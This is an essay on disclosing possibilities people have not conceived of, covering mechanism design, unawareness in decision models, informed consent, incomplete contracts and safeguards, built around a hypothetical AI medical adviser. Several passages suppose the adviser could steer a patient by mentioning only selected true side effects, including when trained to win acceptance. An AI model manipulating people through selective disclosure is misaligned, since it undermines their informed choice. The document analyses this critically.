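Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, illustrate the difference between raising a possibility and giving information about it with a warning that digging near a railway station "may or may not" turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The warning is true whatever happens, so it carries no information. But a client who had never thought of bombs can now ask the builder how likely one is and how long the delay would be. Before the warning, the client could have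 asked only whether there was anything else to know, and the builder would have decided what to mention.

A client who already knew about bombs could also learn from a builder's silence about them, since it may mean bad news. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) reviews research showing that people who are unaware of a possibility can't draw this inference, because they don't notice that it was left out. In one model it describes, an insurer has an incentive to mention only some of the relevant risks in a contract.

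Disclosure is also hard to undo. If the adviser learns that the new medicine does not cause the third effect, the patient can give that effect probability zero, but will still know about it and may wonder whether the next medicine causes it. By contrast, if a clinical trial turns out to be fraudulent, the patient can return to their earlier probabilities.

Merely mentioning a possibility can change a decision. Suppose the patient would value the third effect at −50, assigns it probability *p* on hearing of it, and still considers success four times as likely as failure. The new medicine is then worth 80(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 80 − 130*p*, which is less than the old medicine's 60 if *p* is above about 0.15. A patient who guesses 0.1 will therefore take the new medicine, but one who guesses 0.2 will not. An adviser that knows how common the effect is should say so when it introduces the concept.

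### Paying people to share what they know

People often have a reason to keep possibilities to themselves. Pram and Schipper give the example of two bidders for an object. One is fully aware and values it at 2. The other values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if they knew of a possibility they have not conceived. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the aware bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If the aware bidder had mentioned the possibility, the other would have bid 3 and won. The aware bidder therefore stays silent, and the object goes to the person who would value it less if both were fully aware.

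Pram and Schipper design a procedure, the dynamic elaboration mechanism, that removes this incentive:

1. Each participant reports their costs or values in as much detail as they can.
2. A mediator combines all the possibilities mentioned in the reports and sends everyone the same list.
3. Participants extend their reports to cover the whole list, without changing what they said before.
4. When nobody has anything to add, the mediator chooses the outcome with the highest total value.

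For example, a contractor bids 64 for a project, with 23 for item *a* and 41 for item *b*. A rival bids 67, with 38 for *b* and 29 for item *c*. Neither bid covers all three items. Once both contractors know about all three, the first adds 16 for *c* and wins with a complete bid of 80.

The payments build on a standard method that makes honest reporting each person's best strategy by charging people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. Pram and Schipper add a reward for the first participant to report the full list of possibilities, provided no one else reports it at the same time. The reward covers the most that this participant could lose by revealing the possibilities, and the others share the cost. In the auction, the aware bidder receives 1 for mentioning the possibility, the same amount they would have gained by staying silent. The other bidder wins, pays 2 for the object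 and funds the reward.

Pram and Schipper prove that participants then do best, as far as they can foresee, by reporting honestly and fully at every stage, whatever the others do. The outcome is the best one given everything that anyone knows, and the procedure needs at most three stages. In one version, the organiser never runs a deficit.

The result holds only if participants can express their values in money and if those values, once participants know the possibilities, do not depend on what others know. Participants can hide possibilities they know about, but cannot describe ones they have not conceived. People may also regret taking part. In another example, a bidder who expected to win nothing and pay nothing learns the object is worth 2 to them, wins it and owes 3. Someone who suspects they are unaware of something might refuse to join. Pram and Schipper avoid this problem for suppliers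 competing for a contract by having the buyer pay the reward.

An AI system could act as the mediator, and the results still hold if the mediator adds possibilities of its own. But the proof also assumes that people know what a new possibility is worth to them as soon as they hear of it. Pram and Schipper acknowledge that this is a shortcoming. The assumption is reasonable for a contractor pricing an extra item, but a patient who has just learned about the third effect may need time to form any view of its utility, *u*.

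### What an interested party chooses to reveal

Without such rewards, disclosure depends on whose interests it serves. Francetich and Schipper model a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing the contractor's cost per unit. She offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, and the contractor picks one. She has not conceived of some possible cost levels, but the contractor knows about all of them and can tell her before she writes the menu.

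When she hears of new cost levels, she keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones, as reverse Bayesianism requires, except that she can rule out cost levels at which a contractor would have preferred to stay silent.

If a client is unaware only of high costs, contractors with those costs always tell her about them, because otherwise no contract she offered would be worth accepting. In an example with three cost levels, the two cheaper kinds of contractor also tell her about the high costs, because they look better next to an expensive contractor and she ends up paying them more.

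This can fail when there are more than three levels. In an example with five, the buyer is unaware only of the highest. Once told about it, she might conclude that only contractors with the two highest costs would have mentioned it, and so write a menu for those two. If the lowest-cost contractor expects this, they gain more from silence (278.98) than from disclosure (277.92), so they say nothing.

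If she is unaware only of low costs, nobody tells her, because every contractor would look worse if she knew the work could be done more cheaply.

Unlike the contractor, an adviser may have no financial interest. But if developers trained it to get patients to accept its recommendations, that training would similarly reward it for mentioning only the effects that make those recommendations look good. The patient couldn't tell from the adviser's silence whether it had left anything out.

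### Misleading someone with true statements

Suppose, for this example only, that the old medicine also has an effect the patient has not conceived. This fourth effect occurs in 20 of every 100 people, in addition to success or failure, and the patient would value it at −50. It lowers the old medicine's value from 60 to 50. The patient would also value the third effect at −50, so the new medicine is really worth 54 to them. The patient believes whatever the adviser says:

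| What the adviser mentions | Old medicine | New medicine | Patient chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 60 | 80 | new |
| Only the third effect | 60 | 54 | old |
| Only the fourth effect | 50 | 80 | new |
| Both effects | 50 | 54 | new |

The patient takes the new medicine if they hear about both effects or neither, but takes the old one if they hear only about the third. The adviser can therefore reverse the choice by telling the patient one true, relevant fact. An adviser that knew of 20 such effects could choose among more than a million combinations of them to mention.

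An AI can steer people without bad intentions. For example, researchers usually study a new medicine's side effects closely because it is new, so an adviser that passed on the latest findings might describe only that medicine's side effects. A good safeguard is to look equally hard for unfamiliar effects of every option, including doing nothing.

### Machines that have to discover their options

Computer scientists have studied the opposite situation, in which the machine is unaware of some possibilities. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses actions, receives rewards and moves between states. In the extended model, the agent does not know all its possible actions, but it knows that some may be missing and can use a turn to explore for them.

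Whether the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on *D*(*t*), the probability that the *t*-th attempt at exploring finds a missing action if the earlier attempts failed. Suppose one action is missing and *D*(*t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)². The probability of still not having found it after *T* attempts is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(*T* + 1)²) = (*T* + 2) / (2(*T* + 1))

This is always above one half, so the agent will probably never find the action, even if it knows exactly how much reward the action would bring. If *D*(*t*) is 1/(*t* + 1) instead, the probability of failure is 1/(*T* + 1), which falls to 1 per cent after 99 attempts.

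The probabilities 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, while the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can learn to act near-optimally if the sum of *D*(*t*) is infinite, and in general cannot if it is finite. The faster the sum grows, the less time learning takes. When an agent tests actions at random from a finite set, as a program learning to fly a helicopter might, *D*(*t*) is constant and learning is fairly fast. When *D*(*t*) shrinks quickly, the agent needs someone else to supply the missing idea.

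*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farmer whose barley comes out deformed despite good seed and fertiliser. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer was unlikely to discover the fungus or the fungicide by planting more barley. The farmer also cannot check which earlier harvests had the fungus, so past experience is only partly useful for learning about it.

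*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends this approach to tasks with many steps. An expert watches the agent and occasionally points out an action that would have been better, which the agent may never have heard of. If two pieces of advice seem to conflict, the agent asks what was different about the two situations. If it cannot explain the rewards it has received, it asks what else they depend on. The agent can therefore ask for a missing concept without being able to name it. Similarly, the patient could ask why some people stopped taking the new medicine.

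They tested the agent on two tasks:

| | Coffee robot | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Task | fetch coffee for the robot's owner | shape, paint and join parts |
| Combinations of state and action | 256 | 774,144 |
| Actions known at the start | 1 of 4 | 4 of 14 |
| Variables known at the start | 1 of 6 | 1 of 14 |
| Steps in each run | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Number of runs | 50 | 20 |

In both tasks, the agent learned to act near-optimally, and did so faster than a version that started again after each discovery. When the agent learns of a new variable, it gives 10 per cent of its probability to explanations that include the variable and leaves the relative probabilities of the old explanations unchanged. This is close to reverse Bayesianism, and the results suggest that the rule can be useful for learning as well as consistent with the axioms behind it.

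The expert deliberately gives short answers and tolerates some poor performance before it interrupts. In the coffee task, a very tolerant expert never told the robot that it could pick up an umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough and staying dry added only a little reward. This saves the expert effort and loses the robot little reward, but only because the expert knows exactly how much staying dry adds to that reward. The experiments also assume that the expert knows everything about the task, never makes a mistake and wants to help. An adviser may also want to help, but it does not know how much the third effect matters to the patient.

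### Language models as the source of new ideas

These systems used a formal language that designers fixed in advance. Language models can introduce new concepts in ordinary conversation, and the conversation may affect what people care about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a more personal focus. It points out that a short exchange can change the values guiding a decision even if the model recommends nothing, for example by making personal advancement seem more important than commitments to someone close.

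Participants in the control group read fixed considerations that the same three models had produced, but could not send follow-up messages. This comparison helps separate the effect of conversation from that of reading the models' output, and suggests that a written description of the third effect might steer the patient less than an open-ended chat would. But the patient could not then ask the adviser questions, which is one of the main benefits of disclosure. A compromise is to give everyone the same written description and then answer questions about it. The study concerns values people already had, so it does not show what happens when someone forms a first opinion of an unfamiliar effect.

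An adviser may also narrow the options by producing a shortlist. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models choose less well as the number of options grows, and tend to favour those near the start of a list. Comparing the options in smaller groups and in different orders made the models considerably more reliable. The tests used questions with a single right answer, and did not measure how people respond to shortlists. Still, an adviser choosing from hundreds of possible effects might leave one out because of its place in a database, and the patient could not correct this by choosing carefully from the rest.

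### Deciding what to mention

The simplest rule is to disclose everything. This prevents deliberate omissions, but no adviser can list every way a medicine might affect someone's life, and a patient who tries to read hundreds of effects may miss the important ones. The adviser still has to choose an order and a wording, and either can affect what the patient comes to prefer. Pram and Schipper face a related problem, because participants could raise irrelevant possibilities to earn a larger reward. They suggest ignoring such possibilities when calculating payments, but an adviser has no equally simple test of what is irrelevant to a patient.

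Another rule is to disclose whatever would change the decision. This keeps the list short but is easy to apply badly. Of the two hidden effects above, only the third would change the patient's choice if mentioned alone. An adviser that checked each effect separately would therefore mention only the third, which is the one selection that misleads the patient. The adviser has to check again after mentioning it, and would then find that the fourth effect changes the choice back. To be safe, it should keep checking until no combination of the remaining effects would change the choice.

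Even then, the adviser has to predict the patient's values to decide what to say. If it wrongly predicts that the patient would mind the third effect no more than failure, it will have no reason to mention the effect. It would do better to disclose anything that could change the choice under any plausible value of *u*. The value of telling people before asking them also depends on this uncertainty about *u*. A patient may also want to know about an effect that does not change the choice, so they can recognise and plan around it.

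The remaining rule is to disclose what the person would want to know. The patient cannot ask for the third effect by name, but can say in familiar terms what kinds of effect they want to hear about. They might ask for everything that happens to more than 1 person in 100, and anything that could be permanent or fatal. The third effect happens to 20 in 100, so the adviser would have to mention it regardless of what the adviser thought the patient's values were. Disclosure is hard to undo, so it makes sense to ask patients what they want to know before describing any particular effect. Asking first also lets them say that they would prefer not to know.

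But general categories can miss effects that matter. An effect with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a utility of −30,000 would lower the new medicine's value by about 30 points, enough to make the old one better. If the effect were neither permanent nor fatal, the patient's instructions would not cover it. The best policy is probably to follow those instructions and offer to describe anything else that could plausibly change the choice.

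What developers publish about how their models should behave also bears on the choice between these rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that its models should follow a chain of command, which includes the Model Spec (its written guidelines for models) and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It cites respect for "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as a reason not to let models decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. This respect for autonomy fits best with letting patients decide what they hear, but it does not settle what an adviser should do for a patient who has given no instructions because they do not suspect anything is missing.

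The chain of command also means the patient may not be the only one giving instructions. If a drug company set up the adviser and told it to discuss only certain topics, the patient might never hear of the third effect and would not notice the omission. The adviser could at least say that it has not covered some subjects, which would give the patient a reason to ask someone else.

Checking whether a model follows a disclosure rule is difficult for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes early results on how well the company's models follow the Model Spec's principles across a wide range of scenarios. Such tests can catch a model that omits a known side effect, but they cannot detect the omission of an effect that the test writers have not conceived of either.

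## Can people consent to a plan whose effects they cannot conceive?

The adviser may be unable to explain the third effect in terms the patient understands, and there may be other effects that neither of them has conceived. The patient can still sign a form and take the new medicine, but it is not obvious what they have agreed to.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person's consent to treatment is valid if they have the capacity to decide, agree voluntarily, and have received and understood the relevant information. The patient can think clearly and nobody is pressuring them, so they meet the first two conditions. But because they are unaware of the effect, they may not understand the relevant information, and an adviser who is also unaware of the effect cannot disclose it.

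A lack of understanding matters less for refusal than for consent. Doctors may not force a safe operation on someone who refuses it because of a misunderstanding. An unaware patient can therefore refuse the new medicine, even if it is unclear whether they can validly accept it.

People consent to something under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose. The patient could agree to the new medicine under several descriptions:

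| What the patient agrees to | Does it cover the third effect? | What the patient has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| The new medicine, with a 20 per cent chance of the third effect | Yes | The third effect |
| The new medicine, and any side effect that is temporary and lets them keep working | Only if the effect fits the description | What "temporary" and "keep working" mean |
| The new medicine, and whatever it does | Yes | That it may do things they cannot describe |

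Ordinary informed consent means agreeing to a described effect, which the patient cannot do without a concept of that effect. Agreeing to a kind of effect is easier, because the patient can set limits in familiar terms, such as requiring that it be temporary and compatible with work. But the third effect could meet those limits and still include an experience the patient would hate. The description would then cover the effect but omit the reason to object to it.

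Agreeing to "whatever it does" seems to require no new concepts, but it does require awareness of unawareness, which means suspecting that there are outcomes one has not conceived of. A patient who thinks that success and failure are the only outcomes will assume that the phrase refers to those two. Someone who suspects that there are others can knowingly take the risk, but they have still agreed only to take a chance on the unknown, not to a specific third effect that they cannot conceive of.

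Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose. But *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* points out that people must at least understand what they are authorising. One could defend the patient's consent by saying that the patient authorises only taking a medicine, and that the third effect is just a consequence. That is plausible if the effect is trivial or very rare, but much less convincing if it happens to one patient in five and could change which medicine they should take.

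### What medical research asks of people

Researchers who test new medicines have long had to deal with effects that nobody can foresee. In the United States, a regulation known as the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or support. Researchers must describe "any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts" in language that participants can understand (45 CFR 46.116, eCFR). Where appropriate, they must also warn that the treatment may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable", and promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect someone's willingness to continue. Participants can leave at any time without penalty, and a consent form may not release researchers from liability for negligence.

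The rule therefore asks participants to accept that there may be surprises, but not to accept whatever happens.

The warning about unforeseeable risks suits cases in which researchers and participants are equally in the dark. But the adviser foresees the third effect, while the patient cannot conceive of it. If the rule applied to the adviser, it could not classify this effect as unforeseeable. It would have to describe the effect in language the patient understands, and if no such language existed, it could not meet the requirement. (The rule covers research, so it would not normally apply to an AI system that advises patients.)

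The rule may soon change. In September, Gill (2026) reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that the US Department of Health and Human Services was working on a revision but had not yet published its proposal.

Genetic research is a closer precedent for the patient's situation. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* (2007) discusses how to ask for consent from people who may be unfamiliar with concepts such as "gene" and "DNA", using examples from malaria studies in Malawi. Several guidelines recommend analogies but don't explain how to make useful ones.

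Broad consent covers a described type of future research rather than a particular study. The Common Rule allows it only for storing and reusing identifiable personal information and biological samples. The description must be detailed enough for a reasonable person to expect the types of research that follow. Researchers who do not plan to give participants details of each study must say so, and add that participants "might have chosen not to consent" to some of the studies. An AI adviser could usefully give a similar warning. But the rule is a poor argument for broad consent to treatment, because the new medicine affects the patient's body, while reusing a stored sample does nothing further to the donor's.

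Studies suggest that people who give this kind of consent often rely on trust. *Get this thing out of my body!* (2023) examined a French collection of samples for medical research, including cancer research. Participants agreed without knowing the precise aims of the research. They wanted to help medicine progress and trusted the hospital, and the study concludes that more information would have made little or no difference to their consent. It also warns that the hospital's lack of openness about sharing data with outside institutions could damage that trust.

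*All you Need is Trust?* (2023) reports on people who took part in genomic research in Colombo, Sri Lanka. Some agreed knowing they did not fully understand the research, and others had mistaken beliefs about how they would benefit. By ordinary standards, neither group gave informed consent. But the people who knew their understanding was incomplete could at least decide to go ahead anyway, which the others had no opportunity to do.

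The philosophers Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. They treat consent as a way to waive particular rights and obligations. For example, a patient who agrees to surgery waives the right not to be cut during that operation, but not the right to honest treatment. In a passage quoted in Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent*, they hope to see consent requirements "reformed and reduced". *Advance research directives* (2021) discusses a similar approach for people who consent to research ahead of time, before anyone can tell them much about it. On this approach, whether consent is valid does not depend on how much the person understands.

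This explains how someone can validly accept an unknown risk, but it does not excuse the adviser from trying to explain that risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doctors who find that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try to explain it again, even if nobody has deceived or exploited the patient. An adviser that knows the patient has not understood the third effect has the same reason to keep trying to explain it.

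Dynamic consent lets people use an online system to tailor their choices and update them later, rather than decide only once. *Consent as a compositional act* acknowledges these advantages but warns that a website's design can nudge people's choices, and that people are limited to the information and functions the system provides. It adds that discussions of consent hardly mention how people can revoke it. Dynamic consent would help the patient if someone discovered an effect later, but it cannot include a setting for an effect that nobody has described.

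### Contracts with deliberate gaps

Businesses also agree to plans whose consequences they cannot list. A complete contract would specify what each side must do and receive in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that real contracts usually fall short of this because people may not think of a contingency, may be unable to describe it clearly, or may decide that it would cost too much to cover. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, although neither side would expect delivery in that case.

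The parties to a contract may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more or to let a court decide. Or they can give one party the right to decide whatever the contract does not cover. Under standard economic theory, that right should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect joint profit. That reasoning might favour the adviser, which understands more about the medicines. But a patient's authority over their own body is not an asset to allocate for profit, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people cannot fully trade some things they value, such as rights to fair treatment.

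The right to decide may also give people little control in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a distinction between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, the ability to get the choice one prefers. A patient who can always say no has formal authority over the new medicine. But if the adviser is their only source of information about it, the adviser has much of the real authority.

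Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract, because designers cannot specify everything they care about. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to the written ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would consider wrong, much as the worker does.

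This approach should work well for familiar harms in unfamiliar places, such as breaking a vase. But a community with no concept of the third effect has no custom about causing it. More general customs may still apply, such as not permanently changing someone's body without asking. The adviser could learn from these customs that it should stop and ask, but not whether the effect was acceptable.

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the comparison to language models. They treat the model's action and the reward for it as the contract. They suggest several ways to deal with the gaps, including social norms, economic methods for balancing the preferences of different groups, and written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. They also warn that developers who think of alignment as a contract to complete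 may treat it as a simple agreement between two clearly defined parties and keep the job of fixing it for themselves. Stanczak and colleagues would rather have the people affected by the models help decide what the models should aim for.

The warning matters for consent because the patient may never have agreed to this "contract". Developers may have chosen the adviser's rewards long before the patient asked it anything. Public participation could give patients a say in what an adviser should do when it cannot explain an effect, but participation could not give them a concept that none of the participants had.

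### Agreeing on payoffs instead of events

Perhaps the patient could consent without the concept by agreeing in advance on how good or bad an unknown effect may be. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, prove a result of this kind for business contracts. Under certain conditions, two parties who can assign probabilities to their future payoffs lose nothing if they cannot describe in advance the events that would produce them. They write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened.

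The main difficulty is stopping people from lying about their payoffs. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) shows how to do this, using the example of a seller who develops a product that neither side can describe in advance. The price depends partly on what the buyer says the product is worth. Suppose it turns out to be worth 100 to the buyer, who claims it is worth only 60. The seller knows the claim is false and can challenge it. If the seller does, the buyer pays the seller a fine and must choose between buying the product for 80 and no deal.

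A buyer who really valued the product at 60 would choose no deal, because buying it would mean a loss of 20. This buyer would gain 20 by taking the product, and doing so exposes the lie. If the buyer chooses no deal, the challenge fails and the seller has to pay a fine twice as large, so sellers do not challenge honest buyers. Buyers therefore do best to tell the truth from the start, and the contract never has to mention any feature of the product. (The proof requires that the parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate, or that they dislike risk.)

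The patient could try something similar by agreeing to the new medicine only if they would value any unknown effect above the break-even point of −20 once they understood it. They can state this condition without describing the effect.

However, the theorem assumes that people can forecast their payoffs, and an unaware patient may not be able to. A patient who has thought only of success, worth 100, and failure, worth 0, has foreseen neither the third effect nor its payoff, which might be −50. A patient who suspects that there are other outcomes can write down some possible values, but needs a reason to choose one range over another. Suppose they guess that any unknown effect would be worth between −10 and 10, and accept the adviser's probabilities. They will expect the new medicine to be worth between 62 and 66 and choose it over the old one, which is worth 60. If the effect turns out to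 be worth −50 to them, the new medicine is worth only 54. Maskin acknowledges that expecting people to forecast their payoffs may be asking too much.

Timing is another problem. Maskin's buyer learns what the product is worth before deciding whether to take it, but the patient may discover the value of the third effect only by having it, when it can't be reversed by contract. Before that, they would have to rely on the adviser's prediction to judge whether the condition held. Money might compensate for some effects, but not all.

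### Does earlier consent still bind someone who knows more?

Suppose the patient agrees to a year of the new medicine and begins to understand the third effect after a month. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers a similar question about AI agents that make commitments. An updateless agent chooses the plan that looks best from its original point of view and sticks to it whatever it observes later. This can give it an advantage over others who can predict its behaviour, but sticking to the plan can also be dangerous if the agent failed to conceive of something important when choosing it.

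The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Alice faces a driver who can predict what she will do. If she commits to going straight, the other driver foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0. If she is willing to swerve, the other driver goes straight and she gets −1. A crash would give her −10. Committing to going straight looks best until she realises that some drivers are "crazy" and never swerve. If *p* is the probability of meeting one, her commitment is worth −10*p* on average, while willingness to swerve is still worth −1. She should therefore give up the commitment if *p* is above 0.1.

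A closed-minded agent would ignore the discovery, whereas an open-minded agent works out what probabilities it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of. It then switches to the plan that is best under those probabilities, among those still available. If Alice decides that she should have set *p* at 0.3, her commitment is worth −3, so she drops it.

The same test can separate bad luck from an agreement that did not cover what happened. Suppose a patient would value the third effect at −10 and is one of the 20 in 100 who get it. They may regret taking the new medicine, but it was worth 62 to them and the old one was worth 60, so they would have agreed to it even if they had known about the effect. Someone who would value the effect at −50 would have refused if they had known. It is hard to say that this person consented to that risk, even if they are among the 64 in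 100 whom the medicine cured.

The test depends on how people revise their original probabilities, but *Open-minded updatelessness* leaves open both how they should do this and whether they should revise their values in the same way. This is a serious gap for questions of consent, because the patient had no value for the third effect at the outset. If learning about the effect also changed what they cared about, it would be unclear whether their earlier or later values should determine what they would have agreed to.

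Being open-minded also makes agents easier to exploit. A sane driver can keep going just to make Alice think of crazy drivers, and she will swerve. Similarly, if patients could drop an agreement only after learning of a new possibility, anyone who wanted them to stop would have a reason to suggest frightening ones. Agents could refuse to reconsider whenever doing so would leave them open to exploitation, but they would sometimes have to stick to plans they now considered bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers the open-minded rule despite this weakness.

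Medical research is more permissive than either rule because it lets participants withdraw for any reason, including bad luck. That seems right when the plan concerns a person's own body. The open-minded test is more useful for judging whether earlier consent covered something that has already happened. It may also help with joint plans that other people rely on, such as a town's agreement to host a new kind of power station.

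### Safeguards for a novel plan

When people cannot understand an effect in advance, a well-designed plan can at least reduce how much depends on their first agreement. Four common safeguards deal with different problems:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged approval | Nobody has discovered the effect yet | Delay, and risk to the people who go first |
| Reversible steps | The person discovers the effect when it is too late to stop | Giving up options that work better but are permanent |
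| Fresh consent for new kinds of effect | The original agreement did not cover the effect | Interruptions, and disputes about what counts as new |
| Trusted representative | The person cannot understand the effect, but someone else can | The representative may have different values or interests |

With staged approval, a few people try the plan first, and others decide whether to join after seeing the results. If an effect occurs in one person in five, a trial of 20 people has only about a 1 per cent chance of missing it. But a trial of 100 people has about a 90 per cent chance of missing an effect that occurs in one person in 1,000. A trial of any size will miss an effect that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts, or that everyone mistakes for an ordinary failure. Staging also only reduces the number of people who must agree without any results to look at, because those who go first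 still have to.

Reversible steps can protect people from lasting effects they would dislike, while giving up little benefit. Suppose a short-acting version of the new medicine works for 61 patients in 100 instead of 64, but anyone who gets the third effect can stop and return to their previous state. If the brief experience itself does not matter much, this version is worth 61 to every patient, whatever they think of the effect. Compared with the ordinary version, a patient who would value the permanent effect at −50 gains 7 points, while one who would value it at −10 loses 1 point. However, designers can promise to reverse only the effects they know about.

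Fresh consent extends the Common Rule's requirement to tell participants about new findings. It is most useful when the patient can still stop, so it suits reversible steps. The hard part is deciding which effects are new. If the patient agreed to "some discomfort", an adviser could count the third effect as discomfort and never ask. If the adviser asked about every small variation, the patient might start agreeing without reading. The adviser should therefore not be the only judge of whether the original description covered an effect.

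A trusted representative could help with that judgement. When patients lack the capacity to decide, doctors turn to a proxy or to instructions the patient left in advance. The unaware patient has this capacity, so they should be able to choose and dismiss their representative. A specialist who understood the third effect could question the adviser about it and relate the answers to what the patient cares about, but the specialist would still have to guess how the patient would value the effect.

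If only AI systems understood the effect, the representative would have to be another AI system. The patient would then need some reason to think that this system did not share the adviser's blind spots or incentives, but might be no better able to judge that than to judge the effect. It would therefore be safer to go ahead with the plan only if the patient and the representative both agreed, although some patients would then miss treatments they would have been glad to have.
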